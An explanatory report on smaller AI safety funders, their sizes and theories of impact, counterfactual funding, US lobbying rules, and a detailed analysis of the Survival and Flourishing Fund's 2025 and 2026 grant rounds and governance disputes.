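# What smaller AI safety funders believe works, and what they fund

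## What smaller funders disagree about, and how to read a grant list

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, either through misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, or through humans losing control of very capable systems. Companies and governments pay for some of this work, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest, including university research, independent testing, think tanks, courses and campaigns. The largest grantmaker by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, also plans to spend heavily. "Smaller funders" here means all other AI safety funders, though several now give tens of millions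 of dollars a year.

The best single overview of their size is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which gives these figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it is | Moved in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (for scale) | Largest AI safety grantmaker | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation (for scale) | Nonprofit with a stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
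| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish pooled fund | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds, mainly with Jaan Tallinn's money | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant rounds, new in July 2026 | $0 | $45m |
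| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | Platform for public proposals and grants | $6m | $8m |
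| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |

Manifund is one of the funders in its own table, and it warns that many of the numbers are best guesses. Longview's $200m comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, AISTOF's $40m comes from private communications, and Macroscopic's $100m is a ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare. Some money is counted twice because some funders finance others. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2m into the first Lightcone Commons round, Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6m, and Moskovitz pays for nearly half of SFF's main 2026 round. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation whose eight listed grants for 2025 total $7.08m, more than Manifund moved that year.

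With those cautions, the smaller funders' rows add up to about $157m for 2025 and about $600m for 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $160m grant to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, and commitments of $352m in August 2026 alone. So the smaller funders are growing fast, but Coefficient Giving is much larger and also growing fast, and their choices depend partly on what it funds.

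### From a grant to less risk

A theory of impact is a funder's account of how a grant leads, step by step, to less risk from AI. Coefficient Giving, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), supplies material for one when it describes its support for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that Percy Liang created at Stanford University. Written out, the reasoning behind such a research grant runs roughly as follows:

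1. The grant pays for researchers and computing time.
2. The researchers build a test of how well an AI model can break into computer systems.
3. AI companies and government institutes run the test on new models before release.
4. A high score warns them that a model could help an attacker.
5. The company adds safeguards, restricts access or delays the release.
6. Fewer people can use the model for a serious attack.

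Coefficient Giving reports that Cybench has become a key part of pre-release testing. This is good evidence that people use the research, but much weaker evidence that a bad result changes what a company does, which depends on its policy, its competitors and the law.

Advocates start from that gap. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lists liability laws among the restrictions on AI that he wants to see. A funder who pays for a campaign for such a law has to believe something like this:

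1. The grant pays for staff, advertising and meetings with legislators.
2. Voters or legislators come to treat AI risk as a matter for law.
3. A legislature passes a bill that makes developers pay for harm their systems cause.
4. The bill keeps its substance through amendments and court challenges.
5. Developers spend more on safety, or hold back a dangerous model, because harm would now cost them money.

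The doubtful steps in the argument for funding campaigns come early, and failure can do harm. A grant for a test that nobody runs is wasted, but a clumsy campaign can turn a political party against AI safety altogether. A funder may therefore accept the whole argument and still refuse to fund a particular campaigner.

### Four questions on which funders differ

Smaller funders disagree about whether to fund technical research or policy and advocacy. Technical research means scientific work on making AI systems safe or on measuring whether they are. Policy work means research, drafting and advice for officials, while advocacy means campaigning, lobbying or public communication. Schmidt Sciences funds mostly academic research, while Tallinn wants speed limits, off-switches and other restraints on AI. The choice depends largely on whether the world mainly lacks knowledge of how to make AI safe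 or the will to act on what it knows. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. Yet he credited most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people who had worked for years mostly out of public view.

Funders also disagree about whether to favour field-building, which brings people and organisations into AI safety or supports those already there, or direct work, which is the research, policy work or advocacy itself. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m by November 2026, aimed at individuals and new projects. The value of these grants depends on what the recipients do later, so they look less promising the sooner a funder expects dangerous AI to arrive. Coefficient Giving has a separate reason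 for building up the field now. It expects more philanthropic money to arrive, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can spend it well.

How useful training is depends in turn on what one thinks of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. A funder who thinks the labs are where safety research gets applied will count those people as successes, but one who thinks the labs' race is itself the danger will see some of them as contributing to it. Funders' own dealings with the labs differ accordingly. Schmidt Sciences ran a joint call for research proposals with Google DeepMind in 2026, whereas Astralis refuses money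 from major AI companies and their employees.

Funders also differ in how willing they are to support confrontational or unconventional grantees. Their reasons include reputation and staff time as well as doubts about the work. Confrontational grantees publicly attack frontier labs or call for AI development to stop. Unconventional grantees may not attack anyone, and mostly risk puzzling people. They include researchers who study the possible sentience of software or agent foundations, the abstract mathematical study of goal-directed systems.

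A funder's answer to one of these questions does not determine its answers to the others. Tallinn wants off-switches, and he has also pledged at least $5m towards a prize for inspections between frontier labs, which require the labs to cooperate.

### Choosing from what the largest funder leaves

A smaller funder has to ask what would happen without its grant. The difference between the two outcomes is the grant's counterfactual effect. If another funder would have paid anyway, the grant mostly frees that funder's money for something else, and donors call this displacement funging. GiveWell's *The fungibility question*, by a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, shows how to put numbers on it. Let *v* be the good that a dollar does at the chosen project, *p* the chance that another funder would have paid for it, and *w* the good that the other funder's freed dollar does elsewhere.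 In a simplified form, the counterfactual effect of the dollar is

(1 − *p*) × *v* + *p* × *w*.

GiveWell estimates that if it didn't fund a malaria prevention programme, the chance of another large funder stepping in would be 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. It values the money that funder could then spend elsewhere, if GiveWell did fund the programme, at about 14 percent of the programme's worth. By the formula, a dollar is worth about 83 percent of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44 percent in Togo.

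In AI safety the freed dollar probably does better than that, since Coefficient Giving would likely spend it on another safety project. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Coefficient would have funded a research group, and that its next-best grant does half as much good. A smaller funder's dollar to the group then achieves 60 percent of its apparent value. A second group that no other funder will support is the better choice if it does more than 60 percent as much good per dollar as the first. A smaller funder can therefore prefer the second group while agreeing with Coefficient that the first does better work. Its grant list would then seem to reflect a different theory of impact, even though the two funders differ only in their position.

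Large donors can try to avoid this by paying a fixed share of what a charity needs. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that this approach only partly works when unmet needs carry over to the next year. If the large donor covers half the gap each year, a small donor's $100,000 this year shrinks next year's gap by the same amount, and the large donor pays $50,000 less.

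But a dollar from another donor can sometimes allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more, because many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. Partly for this reason, Coefficient says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It gives reasons for the multiple but no calculation, and it was recruiting donors when it made the claim. Coefficient also acknowledged that it had been slow to see the rising value of technical research, and said it was glad that AISTOF had funded some of it in the meantime.

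The clearest case of a space left open came in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted fewer strategies on which they felt "more bought in". It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It accepted that it was probably leaving significant opportunities behind and hoped that other donors would take up some of them.

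Good Ventures did not name the areas in its announcement. Todd (2025) drew up his own list in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, after evaluating applications for SFF as a recommender. The list included many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community, a movement devoted to better reasoning whose members were among the first to worry about AI. Todd guessed that many organisations in such neglected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. If his rough numbers are right, a small cut for Good Ventures was a large loss for these organisations.

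Muehlhauser disputed part of this picture. He wrote that Good Ventures did consider itself the wrong funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, but that millions of dollars were available from other donors and good projects were scarce. A critic in the same discussion replied that the funder's reluctance deters people from founding such projects at all. Neither side counted the proposals turned down or never written, so the question remains open. Good Ventures later became open again to funding work on digital minds and, case by case, more right-of-centre policy work. Its refusals also do not bind Coefficient Giving's other donors, who gave over $200m across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

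### What US law lets a funder pay for

Some gaps in a portfolio come from tax law, not from the funder's beliefs. A private foundation, typically the vehicle of one family or company, owes a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying or on swaying a particular election (IRS, *Private foundation taxable expenditures*). A public charity, which usually draws on wider support, may lobby within limits. If it elects to be measured by its spending, it can spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1m a year (IRS, *Measuring lobbying activity*). At most a quarter of that allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to press legislators (Political Law Briefing, 2026). A charity with a budget of $2m may thus spend $250,000 on lobbying, of which $62,500 may be grassroots. Neither a foundation nor a charity may back a candidate. A 501(c)(4),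 or social welfare organisation, can lobby without these caps and take some part in elections, but its donors get no charitable deduction. A foundation may also give general support, which the recipient can spend on anything within its mission, to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying (IRS, *General support grants to public charities*). A foundation with no lobbying grants on its list may therefore still be helping to pay for lobbying, and may believe in it.

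### Turning a list into shares

The workable rule is to class each grant by the recipient's main activity (technical research, policy work, advocacy or field-building), note a second class where one is arguable, and report each class's share of the total as a range. Five grants from Open Philanthropy's list show how wide that range can be. ML4Good received $140,382 for training bootcamps, which are field-building. Timaeus, a technical research group, received $1,557,000 for operating expenses, and Global Shield received $2,320,000 for advocacy. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research institute that also runs fellowships, received $441,613 for field-building and $2,995,207 in general support. The general support is policy work by main activity, with field-building as its second class. Field-building's share of the $7.45m total is therefore 8 percent if the general support is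 excluded and 48 percent if all of it is included. Only the institute's own accounts could narrow that range.

The Center for AI Safety is even harder to classify. It publishes technical research, teaches courses, and organised the 2023 public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Todd reports that SFF gave it $1.1m and gave its political arm, the Action Fund, another $1.6m. If the $1.1m is general support and all of it counts as research, the two grants are 41 percent research and 59 percent advocacy. If the center spent the money on public statements, they are all advocacy. SFF's list would look the same in either case. The legal limits on charities don't resolve this, because they apply to lobbying on legislation and not to warning the public about extinction.

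A shared grantee is poor evidence of a shared belief for the same reason. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF had committed money for both research and field-building. Schmidt may have wanted to fund the research and SFF the field-building, or the reverse. Grants that other funders refused, or were not free to make, are better evidence of what a funder believes.

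## The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025: one donor, several views of what works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the total for each grant and how much of it came from each group of its recommenders, the outside evaluators who advise its donor. Most funders publish only one figure per grant, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who chose it agreed. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn was SFF's only donor. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders took part and the recommended grants totalled $34.33m. SFF lists 88 of them. An independent count, which sorted recipients by their websites, found that about 86 percent of the money went to organisations working on AI. About 7.5 percent went to biosecurity, and the rest went to other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting.

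### What Tallinn wants to pay for

Tallinn's published priorities divide into restrictions on AI and constructive uses of it. He names six kinds of restriction. One is liability laws, and in general terms the other five would work like this:

- Data centre certifications would require operators of large computing facilities to meet set conditions before they could train or run advanced AI.
- Speed limits would cap how fast developers may scale up their systems.
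- Labelling rules would let people know when they are dealing with an AI system or its output.
- Veto committees would have the power to block a dangerous step, such as a very large training run.
- Off-switches would let authorities shut down AI systems worldwide in an emergency.

Tallinn's general case for restriction starts from the "cut-throat race" among the leading labs. He named it as the primary danger and called for a slowdown in the session covered by Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, added that investors now have little influence over these companies. If he is right, a lab that slows down alone falls behind, so the restraint has to come from rules that bind every lab.

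The six restrictions serve that aim to different degrees. A speed limit or a working off-switch would hold the labs back directly, and liability would do so by making it expensive to rush. Labels don't slow anyone down, and at most they help the public notice how far AI has spread and perhaps support stronger rules later.

One critic made a similar point to Tallinn in an online exchange and took it further. The critic wrote that labels are easy to win and useful for informing people, but put little pressure on AI companies. The critic also argued that veto committees offer a false sense of security, because companies and governments have repeatedly influenced, restructured or ignored supposedly independent bodies. Examples included oversight bodies at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the British and American safety institutes, and the EU's AI Office. The critic expected labs to find loopholes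 in certification schemes, speed limits and off-switches too, and preferred to back residents who oppose new data centres, since they are already organising and can use existing law.

The point about labels is hard to dispute. The record on committees is more mixed, because several of them could only advise. OpenAI's board had real power and dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days after staff and investors revolted. A legal veto would be harder to ignore, but a legislature would have to pass it first, and the critic thought industry lobbying had made even liability laws harder to pass.

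Tallinn replied that his list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and that he had forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one. A mismatch between the list and the 2025 grants may therefore mean only that his views had changed. He also said that SFF's discussions often return to uncertainty about whether a grant does good or harm, which gives him a reason to consult people who disagree.

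### How twelve opinions become one list

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for an application, and how that value falls as the grant grows. The first $100,000 might keep a research group open, while the next $100,000 pays for a conference it could do without. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then simulates many ways of delegating his money, the recommenders revise their numbers as they talk, and Tallinn can adjust the results at the end. A simulated extra recommender allocates some money by the average of everyone's estimates. The real recommenders don't need to persuade each other, and the process is designed to favour an application that one of them is excited about over one that they all find acceptable. Ovelle Bio, a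 fertility company, received $667,000 in 2025 although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the choice.

Six recommenders sit on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* defines a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power, and a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life. SFF expects advanced AI to affect both freedom and fairness, since it could widen opportunity or help those in power entrench themselves. SFF keeps the tracks separate because the political left or right tends to claim each value, so a panel looking for bipartisan consensus might neglect both. Applicants can flag their work for the Freedom or Fairness track, but recommenders on every track may fund any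 eligible application.

Tallinn's own views influence the process before the recommenders start. He picks the recommenders, partly at random, from candidates with varied perspectives. An application normally also needs a Speculation Grant, an early payment approved by one of a separate group of people whom Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has chosen. SFF says these people weigh his priorities along with its mission and their own judgement. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. Some projects that don't fit his priorities may therefore never reach the recommenders.

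### Who directed the money

The table compares the 2025 round with the figures in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Source of the recommendation | 2024 | Estimate before the 2025 round | 2025 | Share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $11.78m | $6m–12m | $14.97m | 44% |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $3.29m | $2m–4m | $13.99m | 41% |
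| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2.26m | $2m–4m | $1.80m | 5% |
| Averaged recommender | $1.69m | none | $3.58m | 10% |
| Total | $19.01m | $10m–20m | $34.33m | 100% |

The Freedom recommenders account for 70 percent of the growth between the two years. In 2025 they directed an average of $4.7m each, compared with $2.5m for Main Track recommenders and $0.6m for Fairness recommenders. Tallinn may have trusted them more, or they may have seen more projects that deserved a large grant. The published totals are consistent with either explanation. SFF evidently did not plan for such a large share, and its estimate for the Freedom Track in 2026 is again $2m to $4m.

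At least $2.17m of the Freedom recommenders' $13.99m went to applications that had not flagged freedom, because applications that did, alone or together with fairness, received only $11.82m from all recommenders combined. The real amount is larger if other recommenders supplied part of that $11.82m. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that recommenders substantially crossed the boundaries between tracks. The track totals are better evidence of what a few individuals wanted to fund than of what freedom or fairness requires.

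### The ten largest grants

Ten grants make up $12.96m, or 38 percent of the round. The table gives each recipient's main activity and any arguable second class.

| Recipient | Work | Grant | Main activity | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts and scenarios of AI progress | $2,035,000 | Policy work | Advocacy |
| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls that support the case for regulation | $1,635,000 | Advocacy | Policy work |
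| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Public case for halting the race to superhuman AI, and research on enforcing a halt | $1,607,000 | Advocacy | Policy work |
| SecureDNA | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | $1,500,000 | Biosecurity | Technical research |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The online forum LessWrong and a conference venue | $1,311,000 | Field-building | None |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | $1,133,000 | Technical research | Advocacy |
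| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Research for governments | $1,022,000 | Policy work | None |
| PIBBSS | Fellowships that bring researchers from other sciences into AI safety | $1,014,000 | Field-building | Technical research |
| FAR.AI | Safety research and events | $919,000 | Technical research | Field-building |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Training and support for reporters who cover AI | $783,000 | Field-building | Advocacy |

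SecureDNA fits none of the four classes well. Its screening can stop someone from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus, whether or not an AI system helped them, so the grant counts as technical research only in the high estimate. Tarbell's second class is also debatable, since reporters may inform the public about AI without wanting to change the law.

| Class | Low share | Share by main activity | High share |
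|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 0% | 25% | 56% |
| Policy work | 8% | 24% | 49% |
| Field-building | 10% | 24% | 31% |
| Technical research | 0% | 16% | 35% |
| Biosecurity | 0% | 12% | 12% |

The low share for each class counts only recipients that fit no other class, and the high share counts every recipient that arguably belongs to it. The ranges for advocacy and policy work are too wide to rank the two. Combining them removes much of the doubt, because the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute and MIRI each do a mix of both. Together with RAND, they received 49 percent of the $12.96m. Adding Palisade and Tarbell raises the figure to 63 percent. Roughly half to two-thirds of the money in the largest grants therefore went to influencing governments and the public, which is consistent with the donor's desire for new laws.

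By contrast, seven of SFF's smaller grants, worth $1.67m in all, went to people and groups working on agent foundations or closely related theory, including John Wentworth, David Lorell, James Payor and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. None of Tallinn's six restrictions calls for this work, so the recommenders' own beliefs more likely explain these grants.

### The same applications, valued differently

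Of the 88 listed recipients, 46 received money from both the Main and Freedom tracks. The two amounts were within a factor of two of each other for only 15 of them. Some of the widest gaps were for well-known organisations.

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Averaged recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Encode, which campaigns for AI laws | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 |
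| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| MATS, a research training programme | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |

Each column could be read as a different view of what works. The Freedom recommenders seem to favour campaigners and unusual theory, those on the Main Track biosecurity and established training, and those on the Fairness Track policy institutes.

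The rest of the list fits this only in part. The Freedom recommenders also gave $749,000 to RAND, $538,000 to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and $336,000 to The Future Society, all conventional policy organisations. They are unlikely to have objected to training itself, since they gave PIBBSS a million dollars and were the only recommenders to fund AI Safety Camp. They may have thought MATS was less useful, or that it could raise money elsewhere more easily because it already had Coefficient Giving's support.

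The two tracks differed more consistently on biosecurity. The Main Track recommended $754,000 for SecureBio, SecureDNA's partner organisation, and the Freedom Track recommended nothing. For SecureBio and SecureDNA together, the Main Track recommended $2.18m and the Freedom Track $77,000. Two similar gaps are better evidence than one that the tracks differ in approach. However, the same gaps would appear if a single Main Track recommender had taken responsibility for biosecurity.

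That sort of division of labour is likely. SFF requires recommenders to skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but to investigate only some. At their first meeting, they discuss who wants to investigate which applications. A recommender who knows that a colleague is studying PIBBSS can investigate something else.

Money from one recommender also weakens the case for money from another. If everyone agrees that PIBBSS should have $1m and the Freedom recommenders provide it, a Main Track recommender who admires PIBBSS just as much may see little value in giving more. A figure of $12,000 could then be consistent with full agreement about the right total. The tracks' figures would clearly reveal a disagreement only if each track had chosen without knowing the others' choices, but the recommenders discussed their estimates and revised them.

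The averaged recommender weights the estimates of all twelve people equally, so it tends to fund what many of them rate fairly well. It gave $676,000 to FAR.AI, $431,000 to GovAI and $402,000 to Tarbell, together 42 percent of what it allotted. The Main Track gave GovAI nothing, but some of its members may have valued GovAI moderately and funded their favourites first. High estimates from the Fairness recommenders could also have raised the average, even if no Main Track member rated GovAI well.

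SecureDNA, by contrast, received $1.42m from the Main Track and nothing from the averaged recommender. If most of the twelve recommenders had rated it as highly as that sum suggests, it would probably have received something from the average too. One or two enthusiasts could account for the whole grant, and the same applies to PIBBSS, Encode and MATS. These gaps probably reflect differences between individual recommenders more than differences between tracks. Each recommender is free to publish their own estimates, which would be much better evidence than the totals.

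### MIRI and conflicts of interest

Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, sat on the Main Track, so MIRI's result needs a separate explanation. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest when they first review the applications. The group votes on those conflicts at its opening meeting, and again if new ones arise. SFF did not publish the votes, or any rule about who must stand aside, with the 2025 results.

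Bourgon and Soares probably took no part in judging MIRI, since they lead it and would have given it more than $46,000 if they were free to. In that case, the amount reflects the views of the four other Main Track recommenders, who may also have known that the Freedom Track was funding MIRI. Recusal could also help explain the averaged recommender's zero, depending on how the software treats a missing estimate.

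The 2024 round slightly weakens the recusal explanation. The Main Track gave MIRI nothing that year, although none of the three Main Track recommenders who gave their names worked there. The other three stayed anonymous, however. The Freedom Track gave MIRI only $54,000 in 2024, then almost thirty times as much in 2025, and two of its three members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years. A change in MIRI's plans or finances could explain that increase, as could a change of mind, but a lasting difference of outlook between the tracks could not.

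An organisation can receive SFF funding even if someone connected with it sits on the panel. In 2024 the Freedom Track recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute, which Mowshowitz founded, though the full amount may have come from the recommendations of his two fellow panellists. Without a record of who abstained, it is safer to leave MIRI out of any argument about what the Main Track believes.

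### How well the grants match Tallinn's list

Every grant on the 2025 list is for general support of an organisation or one of its programmes. No grant's stated purpose is a speed limit, a liability law or any other item from Tallinn's list, so comparing the grants with his list requires looking at what the recipients do.

Liability laws and other binding rules have the clearest support. Encode received $516,000, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $772,000, the Secure AI Project $383,000 and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology $150,000. All four work to change or use the law, and together they received $1.82m, about 5 percent of the round. It is unclear how much of this will go to work on liability, because the groups can spend the money on any bill or case within their missions.

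Most of the money for speed limits and off-switches went to MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development and studies how they could enforce a halt. RAND has studied how to build controls into AI chips, which would help certify data centres and shut them down. Other grants support outside scrutiny of frontier labs, which any enforceable limit would need. AI Lab Watch, which compares the labs' safety practices, received $371,000, and OAISIS, which helps whistleblowers, received $251,000.

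None of the 88 recipients is clearly devoted to labelling or veto committees. Grants to broader groups may have paid for some work on them, and good applicants may not have come forward. The recommenders may have shared the critic's low opinion of both ideas, or neglected them for other reasons.

Constructive uses of AI did not do much better. The AI & Democracy Foundation, the Meaning Alignment Institute and the Plurality Institute all look for ways technology could help people make decisions together. They received $444,000 between them, a little over 1 percent of the round. Adding the forecasting groups Metaculus and Sage Future, whose link to constructive AI is looser, raises the share to 4 percent.

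SFF's rounds are only part of Tallinn's giving, so a small sum here doesn't necessarily mean he lacks interest. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) puts the grants funded by his donations in 2024 at $51m, while SFF expected to distribute $19.86m in that year's round. He may have used the rest to fund a priority that received little through SFF. The 2025 list does suggest that his money went heavily towards restraint in general, while other people chose what form that restraint took.

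### Money that depended on other donors

Matching pledges made up $9.71m, or 28 percent, of the $34.33m. Tallinn pays these only as a recipient raises money elsewhere, so recipients were not certain to receive the full amount. The pledges were new in 2025, and Tallinn described them as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

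Applicants could refuse a pledge, but those who accepted one got a better evaluation, because the software counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect. Applicants also chose the matching rate. At a rate of 1, Tallinn adds a dollar for each dollar from other donors, and at a rate of 0.25 he adds 25 cents. SFF lists 29 pledges worth $8.83m. To claim the full amount, recipients had to raise about $15.4m from others. GovAI, FAR.AI, Lightcone and the Effective Institutions Project, which had all chosen the 0.25 rate, had to raise about $9.1m of that. The last deadlines passed on 30 September 2026.

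This makes the large grants harder to interpret. Of the $12.96m in the ten largest, $5.26m was conditional. Pledges made up $994,000 of PIBBSS's $1.01m and $1.39m of MIRI's $1.61m, so two of the widest gaps between the Freedom and Main tracks are mostly money that depended on other donors. A recommender might support $1m on those terms but much less as an unconditional grant, so the size of a conditional grant reflects the terms the applicant chose as well as belief in the work.

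### What changed from 2024

Total recommendations grew by 81 percent between the rounds, but the growth was uneven. Only Palisade and Tarbell were among the ten largest recipients in both years. Recommendations rose from $142,000 to $1.64m for the AI Policy Institute, from $505,000 to $2.04m for the AI Futures Project, and from $128,000 to $1.5m for SecureDNA. They fell from $639,000 to $289,000 for MATS and from $1.15m to $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, although the center kept a Speculation Grant of about $434,000.

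All four named Main Track recommenders in 2025 were new to the published list, while the donor, Tallinn, stayed the same. The turnover in grants is what one would expect if the recommenders' beliefs mattered more than Tallinn's in choosing among organisations. But recipients' needs also changed, and an organisation that has just raised money elsewhere may get less from recommenders who rate it as highly as before. The growth of the Freedom Track's share is harder to attribute to new recommenders, because at least two of its three members had served before. Tallinn sets the value of deferring to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts, so his influence is easiest to see in how much money each recommender directed.

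## The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026: how much advocacy and confrontation to fund

In 2025 a campaign group could get SFF money if one recommender was enthusiastic about it and Tallinn trusted that recommender's judgement. In 2026 such a group also had to satisfy Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company of about ten people that runs SFF's process and arranges its grants. SFC declined to arrange some grants that recommenders wanted to make. The dispute that followed was partly about muddled administration and partly about how much advocacy and confrontation SFF should fund, and who should decide.

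### The round that SFF announced

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) expected to distribute $14m to $28m through its Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, with Tallinn as the only donor. It offered applicants Tallinn's priorities as guidance, so groups campaigning for liability laws or speed limits had good reason to apply. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), a Main Track recommender who hosts debates about extinction risk from AI, encouraged such groups further. He told his audience that all of Tallinn's proposed restrictions needed technical and policy work, and summed up Tallinn's approach as letting a thousand flowers bloom.

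Recommenders received about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. SFF also planned three smaller rounds with Tallinn's money, worth $2m to $4m each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The theory behind the self-enhancement round is that people who can enhance their intelligence may keep pace with AI and so avoid being replaced by it. These rounds have separate recommenders, and SFF expected to announce their results by the end of November.

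### Limits on advocacy

During the main round, SFF tried out new eligibility rules. One of the six Main Track recommenders, whom colleagues call Zach, described them in *SFF is very suboptimal* (July 2026), a long criticism of the whole process. He found the rules confusing and wrote that some of them aimed to avoid funding "a large fraction" of advocacy projects. SFF may have wanted to cap advocacy's share of the round, in which case the best campaigns could still be funded, or to turn down most campaigns regardless of quality.

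Either rule needs a workable definition of advocacy. Advocacy's share of the ten largest grants of 2025 was anywhere from 0 to 56 percent, depending on whether groups such as MIRI and the AI Policy Institute count as advocacy. A 30 percent ceiling could therefore have changed nothing that year or forced large cuts. Zach put "advocacy" in quotation marks, perhaps because the term is hard to define.

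He thought the rules would make SFF miss some good grants. He also thought they wasted evaluators' time on applications that were later excluded and left some groups unsure where they stood. In the comments, a second recommender from the same round endorsed his criticisms but withheld their own most important one, because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a final policy in September. The recommender didn't name the subject, though the date fits the policy on refusing grants that SFC explained that month.

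Recommenders had another reason for alarm, because SFC had told them and the people who approve Speculation Grants that a panel of outside organisations would vote to approve or veto some of the proposed grants.

### SFC's refusals and the panel that advised it

SFC gave its account on 9 September in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). SFC says that it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make, and that it may therefore object to a proposed grant and decline to arrange it. It is most likely to do so when it believes the possible harm outweighs the benefits.

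For some proposals that balance was in dispute, so SFC wanted advice from organisations it trusted, especially ones working in the same area as the applicant. It invited organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding. Nine accepted, and four agreed to let SFC name them:

- the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley
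- FAR.AI, the research nonprofit
- the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank

SFC asked the nine to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, with any comments. If all those proposals came from the main round, the panel reviewed about one application in six. SFC typically tells recommenders the number of positive and negative opinions. Only SFC's staff and the donors can see what each organisation wrote, so that members can speak freely.

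SFC also corrected its earlier description of the panel. The panel can't decide anything and has no formal role in the S-Process, and its opinions don't bind SFC. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, took responsibility for the error, which SFC attributed to internal confusion about the panel's purpose.

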